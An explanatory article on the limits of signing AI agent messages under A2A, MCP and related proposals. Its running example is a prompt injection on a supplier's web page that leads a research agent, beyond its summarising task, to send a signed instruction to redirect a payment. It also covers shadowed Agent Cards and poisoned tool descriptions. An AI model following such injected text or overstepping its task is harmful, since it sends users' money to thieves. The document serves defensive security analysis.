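# Why cryptographic signing of agent messages cannot certify the origin of paraphrased content

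## What are signed agent messages, and where does paraphrase enter?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads text, calls tools and sends messages. Agents from different companies now message one another, sometimes to place an order or request a payment. The receiver, the agent or program that decides whether to act on a message, therefore needs to know who sent it. The standard solution is a digital signature, a value that the sending agent's software computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver can use the signature to check which key holder sent the message and that nobody has altered it since.

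A signature is much less helpful when the sender has restated something it read. Agents routinely do this when they write summaries and requests based on web pages, documents and other agents' replies. The signature identifies the agent that wrote the message, but the idea in it may come from someone the receiver has never heard of. Engineers have proposed several ways to record where such ideas came from, including fields in which the sender lists its sources, records kept by an outside service, and labels that software copies from a text to anything an agent derives from it.

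### Agents, tools and other agents

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and the software around it turns it into an agent. When the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a database search, the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes its next output. This same context holds the user's instructions, the pages the agent has fetched and the messages it has received from other agents.

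Two open protocols standardise how an agent connects to outside systems. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), links an agent to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Under the MCP specification, a server can offer tools (functions for the model to execute), resources (data to read) and prompts (message templates). For example, a company might put its stock database behind an MCP server, and any agent that supports MCP could then query it.

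The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) links one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and it has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, with a separate protocol to authorise payment.

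Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card is a published file that describes who an agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working or completed. A Message is one turn of the exchange, made up of parts that can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. An Artifact is whatever the task produced, such as a finished document. The Message matters most here, particularly the part that is ordinary prose from a language model.

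*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient and uses both MCP and A2A to find it. The restaurant's manager agent reads the inventory system through MCP, then asks supplier agents for prices and delivery times over A2A. A supplier agent may take several turns to respond, and may suggest a substitute if the ingredient is out of stock. It doesn't have to explain how it arrived at the suggestion, and may consult private data or call tools that the restaurant knows nothing about.

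That privacy is deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. Agents work together based on the capabilities they advertise and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their reasoning, their plans or how their tools work. Ghumare writes that neither agent gets the other's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This lets a supplier keep its pricing methods from customers, and lets two companies connect their agents without first agreeing on how to build them. An agent may still say what it has read, but the protocol does not require it to, and a receiver would need that information to tell where the agent's ideas came from.

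### Hashes, keys and signatures

A name inside a message is weak evidence of who sent it. Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests, for example, can include the client program's name and version, but the sender fills these in and the protocol does not verify them. According to MCP's *Overview*, nobody should rely on them for security decisions. A signature is stronger evidence because producing one takes a secret that an impostor does not have.

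Signing a message starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed size, called the digest. The digest is quick to compute, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same one, so the digest can be used to identify the text.

The second ingredient is a pair of mathematically related keys, one private and one public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the rules for federal agencies' signatures, describes how each key is used in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). Only the holder of the private key can generate a signature, but anyone can verify it with the public key, which the owner may share freely.

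As a toy example, take the message "Pay invoice 81" and let its digest be the sum of its digits, 8 + 1 = 9.

1. The signer's private key is the pair of numbers 7 and 33. The signer raises the digest to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Nine to the seventh power is 4,782,969, and the remainder is 15. The signer sends the message along with the signature, 15.
2. The public key is the pair 3 and 33. The receiver cubes the signature, which gives 3,375, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 9. The receiver also adds up the digits of the message that arrived and gets 9. The two values match, so the signature is valid.
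3. Now suppose that someone changes one character on the way, and the message arrives as "Pay invoice 82". Its digits add up to 10. The signature still leads back to 9, and verification fails.

This is RSA, one of the signature methods that NIST approves, but with numbers too small to protect anything. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. The digest is also weak, because "Pay invoice 18" has the same digit sum and would pass. Real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and with a real hash function, changing a single letter produces an entirely different digest. *Making and verifying signatures*, from the manual for the widely used signing program GnuPG, explains that any modification makes the check fail. GnuPG's developers sign their source code so that users can confirm nobody has changed it since its release.

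A signature is computed from a message's exact bytes, regardless of their meaning. "Pay invoice 81" and "Please settle invoice 81" mean the same thing, but a signature on the first is not valid for the second. The language model does not normally sign its own messages. The software around it can hold the private key and sign whatever text the model has written, however the model came to write it.

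Version 1.0 of A2A, frozen in March 2026, specifies signatures for Agent Cards, so a client can check that nobody has tampered with the description it fetched. The same cryptography can be used to sign messages between agents.

### Reading and restating

Paraphrase is new wording that keeps all or part of a source's meaning, and it includes summaries and translations. It enters agent messages during ordinary work, as in an example from the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, where an auto repair shop uses agents as mechanics. A customer reports a rattling noise. The mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and look up the repair procedure for an error code in a manual. It then uses A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part for a 2018 Toyota Camry is in stock.

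The mechanic agent bases its question to the supplier's agent on a customer's complaint, a scanner reading and a page of a repair manual, but quotes none of them. This is reasonable, since the supplier has no use for the scanner's output. If the manual were wrong, though, the mechanic agent would order the wrong part in a well-formed message, and the supplier's agent could not tell from the message that a manual was involved.

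Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It can work because the model receives instructions and reading material in the same context, and nothing reliably stops the model from following a command in a document as if it came from the user.

Agent Cards, the files that agents use to find each other, can also carry an attack. In part 2 of *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) relates an example that the security company Palo Alto Networks described, in which a card's skill descriptions and sample prompts contain text meant to steer the agent that fetches the card.

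### The Northfield message

Suppose a company runs two agents. The research agent reads documents and answers questions about them. The payments agent keeps the list of suppliers' bank accounts and pays invoices. A user asks the research agent to summarise the terms of a supplier called Northfield.

The research agent fetches Northfield's page, which lists delivery times, return conditions and a notice that the company's bank account has changed, with the new number. The agent writes its summary and also sends the payments agent a message: "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417 before paying invoice 81". The research agent's software signs the message before sending it.

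The payments agent checks the signature and finds it valid, because the research agent did send this message and nobody altered it on the way. But the message contains no sentence from Northfield's page, and the user, who wanted a summary, did not ask for any of its content.

The line on the page could be genuine, since companies do change banks and announce it. In that case the research agent went beyond its task, perhaps to be useful, and the payment will reach the right place. Or a thief may have gained access to the page and added the line hoping an agent would act on it, which would make it a prompt injection. The message to the payments agent could be identical in both cases.

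To decide what to do, the payments agent needs to know which story is true, or at least whether a web page is involved. If the user personally confirmed the new account with Northfield and told the research agent to pass it on, updating the record would be reasonable. If the only basis is a line on a web page, a careful clerk would first call Northfield on a number from the old files. The payments agent cannot check the research agent's context, because under the principle of opaque execution agents do not expose their context to each other. It has only the message, the signature and whatever else the research agent sent.

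A signed message has a message origin and a content origin. The message origin is the holder of the key that signed it, and the content origin is the source of its ideas, claims or instructions. When a person writes a letter expressing their own ideas and signs it, the two origins are the same, so it is easy to treat them as one thing. They differ when the sender is passing on something it has read.

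The vocabulary of cryptography makes message origin and content origin easy to confuse. In NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, "origin authentication" comes first among the services that a signature provides, ahead of data integrity and non-repudiation, which means that the signer cannot easily deny the signature later. "Origin" here means message origin. The signature on the Northfield message establishes that the research agent sent it, but the content origin is one line on a supplier's web page, which the message does not mention.

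## What does a valid signature on an agent message prove?

When the payments agent successfully verifies the research agent's signature, it learns that the holder of a certain private key signed certain bytes. How useful this is depends on which bytes the signature covers and how the payments agent knows whose key it is. Agent systems use signatures and related credentials to authenticate an agent's published description, protect a single request, or record a person's permission to spend money. All of these uses assume that nobody can forge a signature. That assumption has been under fresh scrutiny since December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms.

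### Signed Agent Cards in A2A

An agent that uses another agent over A2A starts by fetching the other agent's Agent Card, before it has any reason to trust the card. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, someone who alters or replaces a card can send calls to a different host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare describes a version of this attack called shadowing, in which the false card copies a trusted one and changes only the web address where clients send their work.

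Version 1.0 of A2A lets the publisher sign the card. For the check to work, the publisher and the client must compute the signature over the same bytes, and JSON, the text format of the cards, allows many ways of writing the same data. Two programs may put the fields in a different order or add spaces, and any such difference changes the digest. Canonicalization solves this by fixing one way of writing the data. The steps are:

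1. The publisher's software drops fields that hold only a default value, such as an empty list. It keeps required fields and any optional field that the publisher set explicitly. It also leaves out the field for signatures, since a signature cannot cover itself.
2. It puts the rest in the canonical form that RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, defines. This means sorting the fields by name, removing the spaces between them and writing numbers and text in one fixed way.
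3. It signs the result as a JSON Web Signature, a standard format for packaging a signature with the details needed to check it. A short header gives the signing algorithm and an identifier for the key, and may give a web address where clients can find the public key. The software encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop and signs the whole.
4. The client looks up the public key named in the header, repeats the first two steps on the card it received, and checks the signature against the result.

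Suppose the research agent's card contains this fragment:

```json
{"name": "Research Agent", "description": "",
 "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []}, "skills": []}
```

After the first two steps it reads:

```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Research Agent","skills":[]}
```

The empty extensions list is gone. The description and the skills list are also empty, but they stay because A2A requires both fields. The streaming field stays because the publisher set it. A client that did not remove the empty extensions list would compute a different digest and reject a genuine card.

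A successful check proves that the holder of the key signed this card and that nobody has changed it since. The client still has to find out whose key it is. An attacker can write a false card, sign it with their own key and put that key's address in the header, and the check will succeed. The client therefore needs rules about which keys to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide on the website of software company API7, lists what these rules should specify: which issuers to trust, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card.

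Ghumare writes that signing an agent card "fixes card integrity" but "does not fix identity". A client with no list of trusted keys learns only that some key holder signed the card. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* therefore describes signed cards less accurately when it presents them as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification".

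Signing an agent's card and checking that signature are both optional. The signature covers only the card, which is the agent's description of itself, and A2A's messages remain unsigned. A2A identifies a caller by the credentials the client sends with each web request, using a login method that the card specifies. If the research agent sends the Northfield message over A2A, the payments agent learns nothing about that message from the signature on the research agent's card. The publisher may have signed the card months before anyone edited Northfield's page.

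### Access tokens in MCP

The core of MCP does not sign messages either. In the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, a request consists of a version number for the message format, an identifier, the name of an operation and its parameters.

MCP does define a way to control access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out an optional scheme for servers that clients reach over HTTP. It builds on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. The scheme does not apply when the server runs on the same machine and communicates through standard input and output. In that case, the client takes its credentials from its environment.

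Suppose the company keeps its supplier records behind a protected MCP server. The server rejects the research agent's first request and directs the agent to the authorization server, which grants access. After the user approves the request in a browser, the authorization server gives the agent an access token, which the agent must include in every HTTP request. The MCP server checks that the token is still valid, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that it allows the operation. For example, a token might allow an agent to read files but not write them.

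The token is a bearer token, so whoever presents it gets access. A valid one proves that the authorization server granted this access to someone. It proves nothing about the content of the request, since the same token could accompany a request to list all suppliers or a request to change Northfield's bank account.

Connections to MCP servers normally use TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, which stops outsiders from reading or changing the traffic. But this protection ends where the connection ends. If a company's gateway decrypts each request before forwarding it, a faulty or compromised gateway could change an account number in the request, and the MCP server could not detect the change. TLS also leaves no signature that the server could later show an auditor as evidence of what the client sent.

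Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap*, from August 2026, lists work on stronger identity, including Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Under this standard, the client signs a proof with its own key, so a thief who has stolen only the token cannot use it. The standard proof covers the request's type and address, the time and the token, but not the request's body. DPoP would therefore strengthen the evidence of who is calling without signing what they say. The maintainers also acknowledge that the present scheme assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that act for an absent user or pass part of a job to other agents.

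### Signing an HTTP request

RFC 9421 (HTTP Message Signatures), a 2024 internet standard, describes how to sign an individual request. Neither A2A nor MCP requires it, but a company could add it to either when messages travel over HTTP.

The signer chooses which parts of the request to cover, lists them in a fixed format and signs the list. For the Northfield message, the text to sign might look like this, with the long values cut short:

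```text
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example.com
"@path": /mcp
"content-digest": sha-256=:pX4...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1796376600;keyid="research-agent-1";nonce="b7f..."
```

The first three lines cover the type of request and its destination. The fourth includes a digest of the body, which contains the message, so the signature covers the body too. The last line records which parts the signature covers, when the agent signed and which key it used. The signature and the details needed to check it are in the request's headers.

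The freedom to choose lets the signer leave out headers that gateways often add or rewrite. But if the signer also leaves out the digest of the body, anyone in the middle can replace the body and the signature will still be valid. The receiver therefore has to require a signed digest, compute the digest of the body that arrived, and compare the two. When the signer includes the digest and the receiver checks it, a valid signature proves that the key holder sent this exact body to this address.

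### Signing each MCP message

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes putting a signature inside the MCP message, so that it works with or without HTTP. MCPS is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The IETF has not adopted it, and each version expires after six months. To show the need for it, Sharif cites a scan of 518 MCP servers in use, 41% of which had no authentication.

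Under MCPS, each agent has an Agent Passport, a credential that ties the agent's public key to a name, an expiry date and the web address of a server. A Trust Authority, which any organisation may run, signs the passport. The draft calls the web address the "origin", a meaning that differs from both message origin and content origin.

To sign the Northfield message, suppose that the payments agent accepts instructions through an MCP tool called `instruct_payments`. The research agent's software first puts the request in the same canonical form that A2A uses for cards:

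```json
{"id":12,"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"tools/call","params":{"arguments":{"text":"Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417 before paying invoice 81"},"name":"instruct_payments"}}
```

(A real request would also carry some fields about the protocol version.) The software then builds a second, smaller piece of JSON with four fields, and signs that:

- `message_hash` is the digest of the canonical request. It covers the whole request, including the identifier, the name of the tool and every character of the instruction. If someone changes 4417 to 4418, the digest no longer matches.
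- `nonce` is a string of 16 random bytes that the software generates afresh for each message. It lets the payments agent recognise a second copy.
- `passport_id` identifies the research agent's passport, where the payments agent finds the public key.
- `timestamp` gives the time of signing, for example 09:30 UTC on 4 December 2026.

The software attaches the signature, nonce, passport identifier and timestamp to the original request. The payments agent checks the timestamp, nonce and passport, rebuilds the four fields from the request it received, and verifies the signature with the public key.

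A successful check confirms that the research agent's software sent the number 4417 at about half past nine as part of this exact instruction. None of the four fields is about Northfield's web page. If the agent mentioned the page in its message, the digest would cover that too, but the mention would still be the agent's own account of where it got the number.

Canonical form matters here for the same reason as in A2A. In Sharif's example, a JavaScript program writes the number 1.0 as 1, while a Python program writes it as 1.0. Canonicalization removes such differences in notation but doesn't change the wording, so a paraphrase still has a different digest.

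#### How much the passport is worth

Anyone can make a key pair, so the link between a key and a named agent is only as reliable as the passport. MCPS defines five trust levels for passports. An agent may sign its own passport, but the receiver must then treat it as level 0, the same as no verification. At level 1, the passport may come from any Trust Authority. Level 2 requires an authority that leads back to one the receiver already trusts. For level 3, the authority must also have checked that the passport's holder controls the web address in it. Level 4 adds a security audit of the agent and a live check that nobody has revoked the passport.

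When a client presents its passport, the server must check that the address in it is the server's own. Taken literally, this rule would limit level 3 to clients that control the server's address. That works for the research agent and the payments agent, which belong to the same company, but not for a customer's agent contacting a supplier.

The draft also doesn't match the current version of MCP. Agents that use MCPS exchange passports during the handshake that opens a session. The release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the end of that handshake on 28 July, more than three weeks before the date on Sharif's revised draft. Each request is now independent. The signed envelope would suit this arrangement well, but the two sides would need another way to exchange passports and agree on a trust level.

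#### Signing tools

MCPS also lets the author of a tool sign its definition. The signature covers the tool's name, its description, the format of its inputs and, optionally, the author's web address. The description matters because a model reads it when deciding how to use the tool, and an attacker can hide instructions there. The client can store the definition's digest the first time it sees a tool and raise an alarm if the digest later changes, which would catch a server that replaces a harmless description with a malicious one.

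The signature does not cover the program that runs when an agent calls the tool, or the text the tool returns. A web-fetching tool could have a flawless signed definition and still return Northfield's page with a thief's line in it. If the server also signs its reply, the research agent can be sure that the server returned this text but still won't know who wrote it.

### Workload identity

A key identifies a program only if the right program holds it, and companies that run thousands of programs cannot hand out keys one by one. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for automatically giving each running program, or workload, an identity.

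An administrator first registers which programs should have which names. When a program starts and requests its identity, a SPIFFE service on the same machine examines it from outside, for example by checking the user account it runs under or the software package it came from. If these match the registration, the service gives the program a certificate with a name such as `spiffe://company.example/research-agent`. The company's certificate authority signs the certificate, which expires quickly, often within an hour, so a stolen one soon stops working.

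When the research agent connects to the payments agent, both can present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The payments agent then has good evidence that the program at the other end is the one the administrator registered as the research agent. This evidence is better than a password in a configuration file that any program on the machine could read. MCP's maintainers plan to support workload identities, though their roadmap does not mention SPIFFE.

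The signature on the certificate covers the program's name, its public key and the expiry date. It does not cover the messages, which only the connection protects. The certificate also identifies the program as a whole, so if the research agent serves fifty users at once, it uses the same certificate for all of them. The certificate also stays the same when the model reads a web page and starts to follow an instruction on it.

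### Payment mandates

For payments, whether a person agreed to the purchase may matter more than who sent the message. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025 and which works alongside A2A, uses signed records called mandates to show what a person has authorised. In the first published version, a person present at the purchase signs a mandate for a specific basket of goods at a set price. A person who wants the agent to buy something later signs a mandate in advance, with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date.

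A valid mandate proves that the holder of the user's key authorised a payment within those limits. Unlike the other mechanisms, it gives the payments agent a reason to act that does not depend on the research agent. In the Northfield case, the user asked only for a summary and signed nothing, so a payments agent that required a mandate would refuse to pay, whatever the research agent's message contained and wherever that content came from.

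The protection covers only what the mandate specifies. Suppose the user had signed a mandate to pay Northfield up to $5,000 for invoice 81. If the mandate includes the old account number, a payment to the thief's account ending 4417 falls outside it, and the payments agent can refuse. If it includes only the supplier's name and the amount, that payment could pass. The user might also be deceived by the research agent's summary into signing a mandate with the new account number, and the signature would still be genuine.

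A2A has a more general way to ask for permission. An agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task and mark it as awaiting authorisation, and the request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can answer. As Ghumare explains, the pause does not authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task.

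### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Bytes covered | What a valid check proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A signed Agent Card | The agent's published description, in canonical form | A key holder signed this description and nobody has changed it | Who the key holder is, unless the client already trusts the key; anything about the agent's messages |
| MCP access token | None of the request | An authorization server granted this access | That the sender is the client that received the token; who wrote the request's content |
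| HTTP Message Signature | The parts of the request that the signer chose, including the body if its digest is among them | The key holder signed those parts | Anything about parts left out; the source of the body's content |
| MCPS message signature | The whole canonical message, through its digest, plus passport identifier, time and nonce | The passport's key holder signed this message at about the stated time | What the sender had read; whether the content is true or safe |
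| MCPS tool signature | The tool's name, description and input format, and the author's address if given | The key holder signed this definition | What the tool's program does; who wrote the text it returns |
| SPIFFE certificate | The program's name, public key and expiry date | The program at the other end is the one the operator registered | What led the program to send a particular message |
| AP2 mandate | The purchase, or the limits the user set | The holder of the user's key authorised it | Whether someone deceived the user; anything the mandate leaves out |

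### What signing stops

Without message signatures, a thief with access to the company's network could easily send the payments agent a message that appears to come from the research agent. With MCPS, the thief would need the research agent's private key to do this. The payments agent would also detect any change the thief made to the account number in a genuine message.

Replay takes more work to prevent. Suppose the research agent sends a genuine message, "Pay invoice 81", and a thief at the supplier records it and sends it again the next day, hoping for a second payment. The bytes are the same, so the signature is still valid. The payments agent can prevent this by storing the nonce of each message and rejecting any nonce it has seen before. Without timestamps, it would have to store every nonce forever. By default, MCPS rejects any message more than five minutes old, with one more minute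 allowed for differences between clocks. After six minutes the payments agent can safely delete a nonce, because the timestamp is enough to reject the message.

The receiver has to compare nonces, not whole messages. MCPS uses ECDSA signatures, each of which is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. For any valid pair, the pair *r* and *n* − *s* is also valid for the same message, where *n* is a fixed public number. Anyone can work out the second pair without the private key. A thief could therefore copy a message and replace its signature with the second valid one, and a receiver that looked only for identical messages would accept the copy as new. MCPS prevents this by checking for repeated nonces, since the nonce is the same in both copies, and by requiring signers to use the smaller of the two possible values of *s*.

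An attacker might also flood the receiver with messages to fill its memory. Sharif recommends limiting the rate of messages and, as a last resort, discarding the nonces that have gone unused for longest. But if the receiver discards a nonce before its six minutes are up, a replay of the message that carried it will succeed.

Some messages are repeated for legitimate reasons. A2A allows an agent to send the same notification twice in case the first was lost, and Ghumare advises developers to make sure a second delivery has no further effect.

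Signatures also help with later investigations. If the payment to the account ending 4417 turns out to be a mistake, the signed message is evidence that the research agent sent the instruction. Its operator cannot easily blame someone else, and investigators know whose logs to examine first. Sharif points out that such records can have legal consequences and may conflict with privacy rules, so operators need a policy on how long to keep them.

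Sharif also writes that MCPS shows who wrote a tool or sent a message, which the draft calls provenance, and that developers should not take a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. The draft lists three threats that MCPS does not defend against: a malicious tool from a legitimate server, a compromised Trust Authority and a stolen agent key. None of these applies to the Northfield message. The research agent's key is safe, its passport is valid and its operator is honest, but the instruction it signed may still have come from a thief.

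## Why can a signature not show where paraphrased content came from?

Suppose Northfield signs its web page and the research agent signs its message to the payments agent. Even if both signatures are valid, the payments agent has no proof that the page prompted the message, because a language model wrote the message as new text and neither signature covers that step.

### The gap between two signatures

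Suppose the notice on the page reads "Northfield's new bank account number ends in 4417". If the research agent had forwarded this sentence unchanged, with Northfield's signature for it, the payments agent could have checked the signature with Northfield's public key. But the research agent wrote "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417 before paying invoice 81", and Northfield's signature fails on this new wording. It would also fail on a distorted version or an unrelated sentence, so the payments agent can't tell from the failure how the two texts are related.

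The research agent can sign the new text only with its own key, and that is the only valid signature the payments agent receives.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same loss in agents with long-term memories, where a later component may read the same claim but be unable to tell whether it began as outside text, someone's preference, a model's inference or an authorised rule. If the agent dropped the source when it wrote the memory, checking the wording afterwards will not recover the source.

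### What the signature adds to the message

Call everything that led the research agent to write the message its history: the user's requests, the pages it read and the model's own choices. The history shapes the message, and the software then computes the signature from the message and the key:

```text
history → message → signature
```

The history affects the signature only through the message, so once the payments agent has the message, the signature gives it no more information about the history.

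For example, suppose the payments agent knows that the research agent sent the message, but not whether a poisoned page or the user's request prompted it. Past experience suggests that 10% of such messages start with a poisoned page. The model produces this exact wording with probability 0.02 after a poisoned page and 0.01 after a user's request.

| History | Prior probability | Probability of this wording | Product | Share of the total |
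|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned page | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 18% |
| User's request | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 82% |

The wording has raised the probability of a poisoned page from 10% to about 18%. The payments agent then verifies the signature. Because the research agent's software signs whatever the model writes, a valid signature has probability 1 whether or not the page was poisoned. Verifying it therefore leaves the probability of a poisoned page at about 18%.

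The general derivation uses Bayes' rule. Let *H* be a history, *M* the message and *S* the signature, and read P(*A* | *B*) as the probability of *A* given *B*:

```text
P(H | M, S) = P(H | M) × P(S | M, H) / P(S | M)
```

Because the signature depends only on the message and the key, P(*S* | *M*, *H*) equals P(*S* | *M*). Their ratio is 1, so P(*H* | *M*, *S*) = P(*H* | *M*). This result does not depend on the strength of the cryptography, so a longer key or a better algorithm would not change it.

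*M* has to include everything the software signs, including any timestamp. A timestamp one second after the agent fetched Northfield's page may well be a clue, but the clue comes from the time itself, so an unsigned timestamp that the payments agent trusted would be just as useful. Some signature methods also use a random number, which makes no difference as long as the software picks it independently of what the agent has read.

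A signature does rule out histories in which someone else sent the message. Suppose the payments agent thought there was a 50% chance that an outsider had forged the message. The poisoned page would then start at about 9% and the user's request at 41%. A valid signature rules out forgery, which doubles these probabilities to about 18% and 82%. The poisoned page becomes more likely because a deceived agent's signature is still genuine, and the ratio between the page and the user's request stays at 2 to 9.

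*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a similar argument to prove that authenticity does not imply truth. In the proof, two worlds have the same keys, signed bytes and verifier inputs, but a signed statement is true in one and false in the other. The verifier behaves identically in both, so it cannot be guaranteed to be right in both. The same proof applies to content origin if the worlds differ instead in who first supplied the account number.

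More signatures do not help either. If the payments agent restates the instruction to a bank's agent and signs it, the bank has another valid signature but no more evidence about Northfield. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim gains standing by crossing a trusted interface. The paper argues that a step strengthens a claim only if it adds an observation or a rule of inference that someone has independently validated. Signing a restated claim adds neither, although the paper's own examples are language models wrapped as "expert" tools and agents that approve each other's conclusions.

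### Text that either party could have written

The payments agent's ability to recognise the origin from the text itself is limited. Kawada and Kellis (2026) prove this limit in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, as part of a study of how models use outside information. They distinguish what a text asserts about its origin (claimed provenance) from its position in the conversation (role-based provenance) and from an origin that someone has established outside the text (authenticated provenance).

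In one of Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic trials, the user asks for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and adds that a calculator showed 137. The user's sentence is the only evidence the model has that a calculator was involved. Across twelve models, they found that such cues about the source changed how much weight a model gave to a suggested answer. Anyone who can write such a cue can therefore get a model to give an answer more weight.

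Their formal result compares two probability distributions over everything the model might read: one for when a tool wrote the text, the other for when a user did. If some text has positive probability under both, nobody can identify the origin from the text with certainty. The smallest possible error rate, when the two origins are equally likely beforehand, is

```text
½ × (1 − TV)
```

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.4, even the best possible rule is wrong 30% of the time. An attacker who can imitate the tool's text perfectly brings the distance down to 0, and the rule does no better than a coin toss. In the Northfield example the two histories are not equally likely, and the best guess is always "user's request", which is wrong in 18% of the cases where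 this message arrives.

Kawada and Kellis also show that a tag restores identification if it is made with a key that the writer of the text does not have. They suggest a message authentication code (MAC), which is like a signature except that the same secret key makes and checks the tag. A user without the tool's key has a negligible chance of producing a valid tag, so the distance approaches 1 and the error rate approaches 0. Ordinary software has to check the tag before the model reads the text. A model that only saw the words "tag verified" could not rely on them, because anyone could write them.

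*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, tags users' messages in this way. The tag covers the user's identifier and a digest of the message, among other fields. A web page that contains the sentence "the owner approved this payment" does not gain the owner's authority, because the page's author cannot make the owner's tag.

This works as long as the text stays the same. Suppose the tool that fetches web pages tags everything it returns. The research agent's software can confirm that the notice about account 4417 arrived through that tool and not from the user. Then the model paraphrases the notice. The tool's tag does not match the new bytes, and the research agent can only make a new tag with its own key. It can use that key whether the page or the user prompted the message, so the new tag gives no evidence of which one did. The writer now has the key, which the MAC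 was supposed to prevent.

The tool could make a new tag for the paraphrase, but it would first have to check whether the paraphrase was faithful. Several other possible solutions have the same problem.

### A signed list of sources

The simplest addition is a line in which the research agent names its sources. The agent signs this line with everything else, so the list becomes part of *M*. The derivation then applies again, and the signature proves only who wrote the list.

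The list can still be useful evidence. Suppose the message ends with "Source: user's request", which the agent always writes when it followed the user and writes half the time when it followed a poisoned page. The product for the poisoned page falls from 0.002 to 0.001, the product for the user stays at 0.009, and the probability of a poisoned page drops from 18% to 10%. But if the thief's text also includes an instruction to name the user as the source, and the agent always complies, the probability returns to 18%. The list's value therefore depends on how reliably the agent fills it in under attack, which a signature cannot show.

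Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, a proposal for messages that carry evidence, tested what happens when receivers rely on a sender's word. The test used 712 false messages between agents, such as claims that software tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. Plain A2A accepted all of them. Models of six deployed protocols, including HTTP signatures with replay checks and AP2 payment mandates, accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh designed the test for a competing protocol, so the exact totals depend on which kinds of falsehood it included. Still, a dishonest or mistaken agent can sign a false statement as easily as a true one.

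### Attaching the source's own words

The research agent could instead attach Northfield's signed notice to its message. The payments agent could then confirm that the holder of Northfield's key signed the notice and take the account number from it rather than from the paraphrase.

The payments agent still has no proof that the message follows from the notice. Suppose the full notice reads "From 1 March, please send payments in euros to the account ending 4417", while invoice 81 is in dollars and due in December. Northfield's signature on the notice and the research agent's signature on the message are both valid, but the instruction is wrong. To notice this, the payments agent has to compare the meanings of the two texts, which a signature check does not do.

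The attachment also doesn't show that the agent had no other source. The notice may be genuine and harmless, while the instruction to change the account came from a thief's email that the agent left out. Ghosh lists this among the things PCM cannot prove, because the sender chooses which records to disclose, so a missing record is not evidence that nothing happened. Alpay and Alpay likewise treat the completeness of the source list as an assumption that signing cannot establish. Append-only logs let an agent prove that a given record is present, but they don't solve this problem because an event may never have been logged.

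### Signatures that survive editing

Cryptographers have designed signatures that remain valid after certain changes. A redactable signature lets anyone remove parts of a signed text and derive a valid signature for the rest without the author's private key. *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar scheme for quotations from news articles. The scheme works as follows when applied to Northfield's eight-word notice.

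1. Northfield's software computes a hash for each word. It then hashes the first two results together, the next two together, and so on, which gives four hashes. It combines these into two and finally into one, called the root. Northfield signs the root.
2. The research agent wants to quote "account number ends in 4417". It sends these five words, their position, the signature on the root and two extra hashes. One is the hash of "bank", and the other is the combined hash of "Northfield's" and "new".
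3. The payments agent hashes the five words, combines the results with the two extra hashes and arrives at the root. It checks Northfield's signature on the root. It can also see that the quotation is continuous and that three words are missing before it.

The research agent cannot use this scheme for "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417", because the notice does not contain the words "Update" or "ending". Northfield signed words in a fixed order, and the scheme allows the agent only to leave some out.

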